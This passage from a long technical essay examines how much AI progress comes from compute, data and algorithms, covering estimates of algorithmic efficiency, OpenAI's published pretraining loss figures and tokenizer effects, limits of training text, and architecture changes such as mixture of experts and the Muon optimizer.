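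This is a serious problem for any forecast that treats Ho's halving time as fixed. The large gains from algorithms went to developers who could afford large amounts of compute. For a small developer with a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from algorithms of perhaps 20×. Moore's law alone would have given about 32× over ten years.

### Better data or better model design

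Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed, so their experiments can't show how much of the progress came from data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it did. In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that varied the training text as well.

Researchers chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with a newer optimizer, position encoding and normalisation. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select text that improves models. At the largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data was worth 12.0×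 and better model recipes 3.7×.

Those two numbers multiply to 44×, but the 2025 recipe and data together beat the 2019 pair by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. In test scores, though, Patel and Han found little interaction between data and model design. Adding one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation. The two findings are compatible because equal gains in test score need not take equal multiples of compute. Still, the separate figures overstate the gain from adopting both, much as the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues did.

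The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which adds code, patents, research papers and legal opinions to ordinary web pages, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han's benchmarks are in ordinary English, so the patents and code may have helped little. A programming test might have reversed the order.

It is unclear whether data matters as much for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot when developers remove poor text. A large model can absorb more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model must train on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds at the frontier, the 12× figure is partly specific to small models.

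In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach distinguishes the quality of training text from how well it is used. He examines Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2, which reached the original's score on a common-sense test with a third to a tenth of the training tokens. The original model probably went through the same text about ten times, while Karpathy used a larger collection once and balanced model size and data better. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, at a fixed quantity, would have saved 2–4×, and he attributes the rest to using data more sensibly. He is more sympathetic to the case for data on specialised benchmarks, such as those in research mathematics.

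The 3.7× for model recipes also leaves out what Patel and Han consider the main contribution of model design, which is making larger training runs workable. At 10¹⁹ operations, unstable updates, memory shortages and slow data transfer between chips are not yet severe, so the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of the designs that overcame them. A design that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations possible may be counted only as growth in compute.

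The balance may be changing too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to larger models and more data, but finds signs of more genuine algorithmic change since then, including new attention designs and a new optimizer. It also cites reinforcement learning, but adds that models could learn this way only after better data had made them good enough to succeed sometimes.

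### Compute in released models

For each of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, Mertens and colleagues had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and an estimate of training compute. They fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is the score. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures what one company consistently does better than others. The remainder belongs to the individual model.

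Between the first and last periods, shared progress in techniques had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold. This is why compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Results on a mathematics test were similar: shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and compute explained about three-quarters of the best models' performance.

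The 5,000 may exaggerate how quickly compute grew at the actual frontier, however, and so overstate the share of progress that compute explains. The best early model in the sample is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year, which would give about 17-fold growth over two years. At that rate, and with the same 7.5× from shared progress, compute would account for less than 60% of the combined gain.

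The 80–90% figure also applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score. Even after allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile for compute efficiency was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest specialisation, fine-tuning and experimentation as reasons for this gap.

Some of the measured efficiency may come from uncounted compute. In the fit, Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as them. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data, and estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used by the larger models that generate such data.

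The sample largely predates reasoning models, and its last frontier model was the very large GPT-4.5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This is a clear case of the frontier advancing without more training compute.

### The fourfold-a-year estimate

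Dario Amodei guesses that companies now gain about 4× a year from compute multipliers, which is much higher than any of these experimental results. Seven years at that rate would total about 16,000×. Byrnes allows for some slower years and still reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000×, which Byrnes finds implausible given how little the transformer has changed.

Readers of Byrnes's post objected that Amodei was describing the current rate of progress. The same passage gives an older estimate of 1.68× a year, from 2020, and says that progress has probably sped up significantly since. Byrnes replied that he would be surprised by a large acceleration, because the easy improvements should have come first, and conceded only that the rate might have been somewhat lower in the past. But more researchers now work on the problem, and Amodei's wording supports the readers' objection better than it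 supports the 3,000× figure.

Byrnes's objection about double counting is harder to dismiss. If enlarging a cluster lowers it from 60% to 40% of its maximum speed and engineers bring it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× improvement in methods, but an outsider would see only more chips working at the same rate as before. Or a new chip might compute faster with less precise numbers, and engineers might adapt training to use them. A 1.3× saving could then be counted twice, once as better hardware and once as better algorithms.

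Figures collected by a commenter are consistent with this account. Reported utilisation was 30% in a 2019 system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% in several large runs of 2024. Keeping a fairly constant share of ever-larger clusters busy evidently took a lot of engineering. The same commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated the contribution of algorithms, and listed 15 techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that the paper covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023 and that several later ones are important.

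Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, Karpathy's small training project. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, software tuned to the chips 2.5× and better data 8×. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his view was consistent with the total, so the match is not independent evidence.

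Gundlach's analysis provides a partial check on Byrnes's 2.5×. Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about 10× of the saving over the original to hardware and 3× to better data and fewer passes over it, which leaves a little over 2× for software that uses the chips better. The two estimates are close, but Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

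He also analysed the public race to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss. With data and model size held fixed, methods improved by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. The race implies a 6.8× gain from 2019 to 2023, compared with the 2.85× his team's earlier experiments had predicted. He thinks the contestants may have tuned their methods too closely to the race, but that his team probably also missed some innovations.

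If hardware accounts for 6× of the nanochat saving, the remaining 100× equals 1.9× a year. This is strong evidence against a steady 4× a year for models of this size, but weak evidence about frontier laboratories today, because a GPT-2-sized model cannot benefit from changes that help only in very large runs.

The reference problem that undermines the 22,000 figure may affect a company's internal estimates less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues this in a November 2026 post, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He asks whether AI systems that automate research could speed up progress without more compute, so gains that need larger training runs wouldn't count. He thinks companies probably compare new methods with recent ones, which leaves little time for compute to grow between a method's invention and its measurement.

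In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should run the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller run, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The distortion is modest because compute only tripled, whereas it grew more than 100,000-fold between the LSTM experiments and the frontier models of 2023.

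Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the numbers needed to check. If he is right, reference dependence alone is not a good reason to reject Amodei's 4×. The double counting of hardware and the uncertainty over what Amodei includes would still be problems.

That last uncertainty matters a lot because estimates are much higher when they include data and post-training. Anson Ho's best guess in the essay for Epoch AI is 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

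| Source of estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Data and model recipes together, small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Training methods at fixed data and model size, 2019–2026 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Reconstructed pretraining gains as compute grew, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | Pretraining gains inferred from published models, 2012–2023 |
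| Amodei | 4× | Compute multipliers at frontier companies, a guess made in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | All training, including post-training, a best guess |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Least compute to reach a given capability level, with post-training, 2023–2025 |

The figures at the bottom are consistent with those at the top because MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can catch up with an existing level of ability, which is easier once a stronger model exists to learn from. Ho notes that a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and that their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain this. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contributed, but he isn't sure they account for the full gain. He also points out that abilities improved over the year before he wrote although training compute grew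 little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do.

The largest gap in these accounts is post-training, which Patel and Han, the race and the reconstruction all leave out. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to establish a reliable trend. On some benchmarks, moving from ordinary models to the first reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI describes this gain as comparable to the arrival of the transformer.

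## Whether pretraining has stopped improving

While post-training was producing gains of that size, many people in the field came to believe that pretraining had stopped producing them. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to train on.

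OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model, and developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Users found it somewhat better at many things, but smaller reasoning models beat it at maths and programming. OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months.

These results were consistent with the scaling law. Ten times the compute should remove only 11% to 30% of the reducible loss, depending on the exponent, so the model should be a little better at nearly everything. That is roughly how people described GPT-4.5. Their complaint was about value for money, and reasoning models had just made GPT-4.5 look like much worse value.

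OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but if Epoch AI's explanation is right, this is weak evidence about what more pretraining would have achieved. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI had no time to apply its new post-training to GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large new model, and it needs high-quality data that people must first design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure to release GPT-5 soon, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. On this account, OpenAI used a smaller model because it could improve that one fastest.

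### OpenAI's loss figures

Opinion began to change in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited better pretraining and post-training, and wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any he had seen. Similar claims followed for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December. Outsiders could not check these claims against loss figures until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements for its base models since GPT-3.5.

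His text gives numbers for only a few models, and the rest appear as points on a chart. Where the table has a description instead of a number, the description is based on Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of that chart or a comparison by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Who gives the value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | OpenAI |
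| GPT-4.5 | similar to GPT-5.5 | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | in the same range as MAI-2 Base | Suleyman |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | Suleyman |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | far below GPT-5.2 | Mowshowitz |
| Model behind the mathematics results | about 0.76 | OpenAI |
| Unreleased internal model | lower than GPT-6.2 Astra | Mowshowitz |

The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08. The series then shows almost no net change for nearly three years, before falling by about 0.15 within a year. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that produced the mathematics results. These figures don't support the claim that pretraining had already improved much by GPT-5.2, at least on this test.

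If Mowshowitz has read the chart correctly, OpenAI had a base model in early 2025, GPT-4.5, that predicted its code about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. GPT-5.2, released ten months after GPT-4.5, was back near the level of GPT-4. OpenAI had therefore not reached a limit on how low it could push the loss. It had built a better predictor, found it too expensive to sell widely, and returned to cheaper ones, so part of the flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose to release.

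Pachocki credits research and compute for the fall in 2026, and says that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's newest models. The announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly attributes that model to years of research and "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Both explanations are plausible, but neither separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

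Microsoft has also scored well below GPT-4's 0.91 using the same tokenizer and test, which makes it less likely that the fall comes from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data. But Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, so a result from Google or Anthropic would be stronger evidence.

### What a change of tokenizer can hide

The change of tokenizer is the most likely cause of the artefact that Toby Ord suspects in the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, according to *Reverse engineering the GPT-5 tokenizer*, and OpenAI roughly doubled that vocabulary with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for that, the points before and after the change are on different scales.

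Bits per byte puts them on the same scale. If L is the log-perplexity per token and b is the average number of bytes in a token, then

bits per byte = L / (b · ln 2)

Suppose the old tokenizer averaged 3.5 bytes per token on OpenAI's code and the new one averages 4. GPT-4's 0.91 per token is then 0.26 natural-log units per byte, or 0.375 bits per byte. A later model that predicted the code equally well, but in 4-byte tokens, would score 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 per token and look much worse than GPT-4.

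Under this assumption, if GPT-5.2 is at 0.91, it would have improved on GPT-4 by 12.5% per byte. In the newer tokens, GPT-4 would be at 1.04, GPT-5.2 at 0.91 and the recent model at 0.76. The figure would have fallen by 0.13 over almost three years and then by 0.15 in one year, so progress would have continued throughout and sped up in 2026.

The assumed lengths probably exaggerate the effect. In OpenAI's examples at the launch of GPT-4o, the new tokenizer reduced the number of tokens in a Gujarati text by more than three quarters, but in an English text by only about a tenth. Much of the added vocabulary went to languages that the old tokenizer handled badly, and program code is mostly English words and punctuation. If the tokens in OpenAI's code became only 2% longer, GPT-4 would move from 0.91 to 0.93 and the flat stretch would remain nearly flat. OpenAI could settle this by counting the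 tokens in its test set under both tokenizers.

A tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026. A second change, to shorter tokens, could have lowered the later figures, but OpenAI's vocabularies have been growing, which usually makes tokens longer. Ord's worry therefore gives much more reason to doubt the plateau than the recovery.

Correcting for tokenizers can also reveal weak models. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy adjusted for tokenization and found that Llama Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, predicted text substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters per token. Pretraining can evidently get worse at one company while it improves at another, so one company's series of models is weak evidence about the whole field.

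### One company's code as the test

OpenAI measured every model on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Using the same text makes the models comparable, and keeping it out of training means they shouldn't have memorised it. Pachocki says he chose this snapshot because OpenAI relies on it most today. He accepts that it would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and thinks general text would suit a comparison that includes them.

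The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. Programming became one of the main uses of language models, so developers had good reason to train on more code. A base model with more code in its training text should do better on this test even if it improves at nothing else. Raschka cites the choice of how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work behind some of the gains. Patel and Han's small experiments showed that a broader training collection can look worse than an older one when the test covers only ordinary English. A test made only of code could instead overstate the improvement.

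The age of the training text might matter too. A model trained on recent text has more examples of recent programming libraries and will predict recent code more easily. But GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021 and GPT-5.2's in August 2025, and OpenAI's chart shows about the same loss for both. Four years of newer code seem to have lowered the loss very little, unless the tokenizer or a smaller model cancelled the benefit. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the code in the snapshot, which might make its style unusually easy for their successors to predict. Microsoft's 0.819 suggests that this isn't the main cause, though the date of the snapshot would help to rule it out.

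The test set is small, but chance affects the level of the curve more than the differences between models, because every model benefits if the set happens to contain unusually easy files. A gap of 0.15 is unlikely to be noise, though two neighbouring points might well be in the wrong order.

Lower loss is also not the same as greater ability. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts human text well also predicts human mistakes. Nobody has a formula that converts loss into skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, responded to the chart by saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki says much the same about the thresholds his own company passed. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's base models got better at predicting OpenAI's code, but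 reinforcement learning also contributed a lot to the abilities that appeared alongside that improvement.

### Whether the text will run out

Sutskever based his 2024 prediction on the limited supply of training text. That year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and some reuse, was about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

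Such a date depends on the number of training tokens per parameter and how fast compute grows. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run on 300 trillion tokens would need a model with 15 trillion parameters and 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, around 1,300 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs will reach that size in early 2028. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run on the same amount of text would need only 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, which the largest runs would reach in early 2027.

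Developers have a strong reason to exceed 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises training compute, but a company also has to run the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the Chinchilla formula, a 26-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with half the training compute. But a model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, so the smaller model saves roughly 36 billion operations per token. These savings exceed the extra training compute after about 10 trillion tokens of use, which a popular model can reach. This comparison extrapolates the formula far beyond the ratios it was fitted to.

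This practice makes it harder to judge the years that look flat. A company can use an improvement in pretraining to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller model, and a chart of loss against date shows only the first. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $1.75 for GPT-5.2. Prices also depend on chips, profit margins and the software that runs the model, but a seventeenfold drop at about the same loss makes it likely that some of the progress went into cheaper models.

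Training on the same text more than once stretches the supply, within limits. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained several hundred models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for what repetition is worth:

D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. With one trillion unique tokens, four passes are worth 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, nearly as much as four trillion tokens of new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 trillion, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 trillion.

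The formula also helps to explain why strict filtering might lose its value in large runs. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens of web text and a filter that keeps the best 10 trillion. A run of 40 trillion tokens makes four passes over the filtered text, which is equivalent to training on about 37 trillion fresh tokens, so filtering helps even if good text is only 8% more useful than ordinary text. A run of 160 trillion tokens makes sixteen passes over the filtered text, equivalent to 105 trillion fresh tokens, or fewer than two passes over the unfiltered text, equivalent to 159 trillion. Good text now has to be about 50% more useful for filtering to help. This calculation treats the advantage of a good token as fixed, which is too simple, but it shows why a filter tuned on small models could be wrong for a very large run.

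Synthetic data is the other way to stretch the supply, and it includes practices with quite different prospects. One is to have a model rewrite existing text. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this on encyclopedia text. A model trained for ten passes over the original scored 24% on a test of short factual questions, and one trained for a single pass over ten different rewrites scored 29%. The rewrites added no facts, so the model evidently learned more of them from varied wording than from exact repetition. Rewriting gets more out of a fixed stock of text, but presumably it too has diminishing returns.

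Models can also generate new training text, such as textbook explanations or worked exercises. A weaker model improves when trained on text from a stronger one, a process called distillation, but this method alone can't add to the strongest model's knowledge. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of their predecessors lose the rarer parts of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this decline is largely avoidable if developers add the synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. A developer who keeps the old data therefore has little reason to fear the decline, but avoiding it is much easier than producing a substitute for hundreds of trillions of tokens of human writing.

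The most promising case is text that software can check. If a model writes a million programs and a computer keeps those that pass their tests, the filtered set contains information the model alone did not have about which attempts were right. The same method works for formal proofs, but not for history or the judgement in a good legal opinion, because no program can check the answers.

OpenAI's loss on code fell in 2026, after Sutskever's warning, so a shortage of text had not yet stopped progress on code. But the series is weaker evidence about data supply in general, because code is where developers can most easily manufacture good training data. A shortage of human writing would show up first in the loss on novels, local news or humanities scholarship, and OpenAI has published no such series. Patel and Han's warning about the limits of synthetic data therefore still stands for most subjects.

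### Loss over time and returns to compute

OpenAI's chart plots its points by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell whether returns have diminished faster or slower than the scaling law predicts. The calculation also requires the irreducible loss, which is unknown, and this makes the result much more uncertain.

The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.5, and 58% if the floor is 0.65. With a fixed method, the factor by which compute must grow to produce that fall is

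C₂/C₁ = ((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/α)

Using the three exponents from the first section gives these factors:

| Exponent α | Floor of 0.5 | Floor of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 9,000× | about 30,000,000× |
| 0.093 | about 130× | about 10,000× |
| 0.154 | about 19× | about 270× |

The exponents come from web text, and code may have a different one. If OpenAI's pretraining compute grew 4.1-fold a year from GPT-4's release to November 2026, it grew nearly 180-fold in total. On that assumption, with an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 0.5, compute more than accounts for the whole fall, even without better methods. With the same exponent and a floor of 0.65, better methods must have been worth more than a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.154 and a floor of 0.5, OpenAI got less from its compute than the old curve predicted, which would be a real deterioration. The tokenizer adds more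 uncertainty. If GPT-4's figure in the newer tokens is really 1.04, the 130× in the table becomes about 2,600×.

Pretraining has probably improved over calendar time, quite sharply in 2026, at least for code. We don't know whether each unit of compute now yields more or less improvement than it used to, and we can't find out from more loss figures of the same kind.

OpenAI has the numbers to make a more direct comparison. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 really have the same loss on the same text with the same tokenizer, the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-5.5's is by definition the compute-equivalent gain, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the floor or the exponent. If GPT-5.5 took a third of GPT-4.5's compute, pretraining became three times as efficient between the two models. If it took the same amount, the methods had not improved by this measure, and the lower losses since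 then may be due more to OpenAI's budget than to its research.

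## Returns from changes to the transformer and attention

If OpenAI's base models did become more efficient in 2026, a better network design may be part of the reason. OpenAI doesn't publish its designs, so the evidence comes from developers, many of them Chinese, who release their models with a technical report. The changes they describe can lower the loss at the same training compute, or reduce the computing resources needed for a larger model or a longer input. Several of the most important recent changes greatly reduce the resources needed but have little effect on the loss.

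### Normalization, position encoding and gates

Normalization keeps the numbers in a usable range as they pass through dozens of layers. The common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared value, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The division turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into about (0.85, 1.13), so it scales down one layer's large outputs before the next layer uses them.

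The attention score q·k depends only on the query and key vectors, so position encoding adds information about where each token is. The 2017 transformer added a pattern of sine waves to each embedding. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead rotates the query at position i by an angle iθ and the key at position j by jθ, with a different θ for each pair of coordinates. The score then depends directly on the distance between the tokens, through the angle (i − j)θ.

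With a gated activation such as SwiGLU, the feed-forward layer computes two widened vectors instead of one and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other gets through.

In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested a long list of published modifications in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Many of those that helped were minor or had been developed in that same codebase, which suggests that published gains often depend on implementation details. RMSNorm and gated activations were among the few that helped, and nearly every developer now uses them. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 1.33× from four such refinements.

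Developers still disagree about position encoding, and the loss doesn't settle it. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a 400-billion-parameter model with no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. They report that this layout and a gate on the attention output let the model handle longer inputs than it had trained on. Alibaba's Qwen team compared both options in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) and saw little difference during pretraining. After post-training, however, the version without position encoding was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping, so the team kept its position encoding, RoPE.

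Other small changes mainly prevent failed training runs. A normal layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Both the Qwen team and DeepSeek now widen that stream to four parallel copies and let the model learn how to mix them. Unrestricted mixing is dangerous in a deep network because a mixing step that amplifies the signal by 10% would amplify it about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek therefore forces each row and column of the mixing matrices to add up to one, which prevents amplification. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this makes a training stage take 6.7% longer.

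Large training runs can still become unstable. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in its loss always came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. It capped those values and, when a jump occurred, rolled training back slightly and continued for a while with slightly outdated routing decisions. The outdated routing slows training by about 20%, but DeepSeek needs it only briefly.

### Mixture of experts

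Mixture of experts is the clearest case of a change that affects both loss and scale. As Sirovatka and colleagues describe it, the router holds one learned vector e(i) for each expert. When a token arrives with vector u, the router computes a score

s(i) = σ(u·e(i))

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The layer runs u through the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighting each by its share of the chosen scores. With four experts, K = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two experts get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two do no work. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

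Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. They get most of the training, and the chips that hold them become a bottleneck while other chips wait. Many developers now add a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, they lower the bias of busy experts and raise that of idle ones. Suppose the bias of the first expert in the example has fallen to −0.65. Its score for selection is now 0.25, so the token goes to the second and third experts instead. Their weights still come from the original scores, so they are 0.67 and 0.33.

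The usual method of balancing load across experts adjusts biases by the same amount each time, so they keep overshooting. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this had helped to destabilise their first runs and switched to corrections that shrink as the load evens out. In a test on a 10-billion-parameter model, *TuringLLM* (2026) found that a router that gives some tokens more experts than others could keep the load more even than the usual method.

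Mixture-of-experts models take less compute to train than dense models of the same size because each token passes through only some of their parameters. In the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, N is therefore the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would perform better, but training it on as many tokens would take 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many, which hardly anyone could afford.

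| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts used | Experts per active expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom, 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion (4.8%) | 8 of 256 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion (3.1%) | 8 of 384 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 16 of 896 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 6 of 384 | 64 |

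Developers are still adding experts. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot AI found that doing so at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss. In the Kimi K2 report, a model with 8 experts per active expert needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a loss of 1.5 as a model with 48. A model with 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and one with 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

Each doubling of the ratio therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 1.2, and the savings don't shrink over this range. But each doubling also roughly doubles the number of parameters that the developer has to store and serve, so returns to sparsity diminish quickly relative to memory: doubling the memory raises compute efficiency by only about a fifth. This estimate is for one developer's models at one loss, and the studies that Forethought cites found larger gains that grow with compute.

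If the K2 result still held for K3, going from 48 to 56 experts per active expert would improve efficiency by only about 5%. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5× better overall efficiency than K2, so most of that gain would have to come from other changes. The claimed gain also includes better data and training recipes, and the report's abstract doesn't break it down by source.

Developers can also add parameters that lower the loss without improving the model much. The Qwen team gave its model a 51-billion-parameter lookup table for short sequences of tokens, stored in cheap memory away from the main chips. As the table grew, the loss kept falling but benchmark scores stopped rising. An architecture search guided only by loss would have kept enlarging the table.

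### Muon and the optimizer question

AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, sets each parameter's step separately, according to the recent size of its gradient. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a weight matrix as a whole. It combines recent gradients into a matrix M, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the update in each direction. A few directions usually dominate, so Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction a step of the same strength and lets the model also learn from weaker signals.

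Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a cheap formula that pushes every strength x towards 1:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. With further rounds, it fluctuates near 1. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore uses eight such rounds, followed by two with gentler coefficients so that it settles.

Estimates of Muon's gain over AdamW vary a lot. Early in 2025, Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon saved 10–15% of the training tokens for models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned ten optimizers separately, because earlier studies had often compared a carefully tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. The best, including Muon,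 were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

If the advantage kept falling linearly with the logarithm of model size, it would vanish at around 3 billion parameters. This is probably too pessimistic, since *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* still found a saving at 4 billion. The two studies' results are also closer than they seem, because using 10–15% fewer tokens is a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18 times. For models of a billion parameters or more, a speed-up in that range is a better guess than a factor of two.

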